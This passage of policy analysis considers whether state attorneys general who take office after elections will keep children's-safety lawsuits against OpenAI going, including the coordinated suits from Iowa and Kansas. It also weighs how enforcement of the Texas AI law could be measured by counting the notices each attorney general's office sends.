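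Iowa and Kansas provide two more tests. Their Republican attorneys general were among eight who filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, less than three weeks before both lost their elections. The other states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat, so the incoming Democrats in Iowa and Kansas would not be continuing a purely Republican campaign. If one state left, the shared lawyers would still have to prepare much the same case for the other seven.

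These are fairly easy cases for a new attorney general to keep. They concern children's safety, on which both parties have recently sued technology companies, and the states have spent little on them so far. If all three successors keep their cases, that will be modest evidence that suits against AI companies can continue after a change of party. It will be weaker evidence about Bonta's suit, which concerns a danger that fewer voters have encountered. If only one successor drops a case, the reason is more likely to be local than partisan.

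Enforcement of the Texas AI law will be harder to track than the lawsuits. A company avoids a suit if it fixes a problem within 60 days of the attorney general's notice, so an absence of suits could mean either that enforcement is effective or that it has stopped. Comparing the number of notices sent by Johnson's office with the number sent by Paxton's would be a better measure, but outsiders may need to file public records requests to get those figures.
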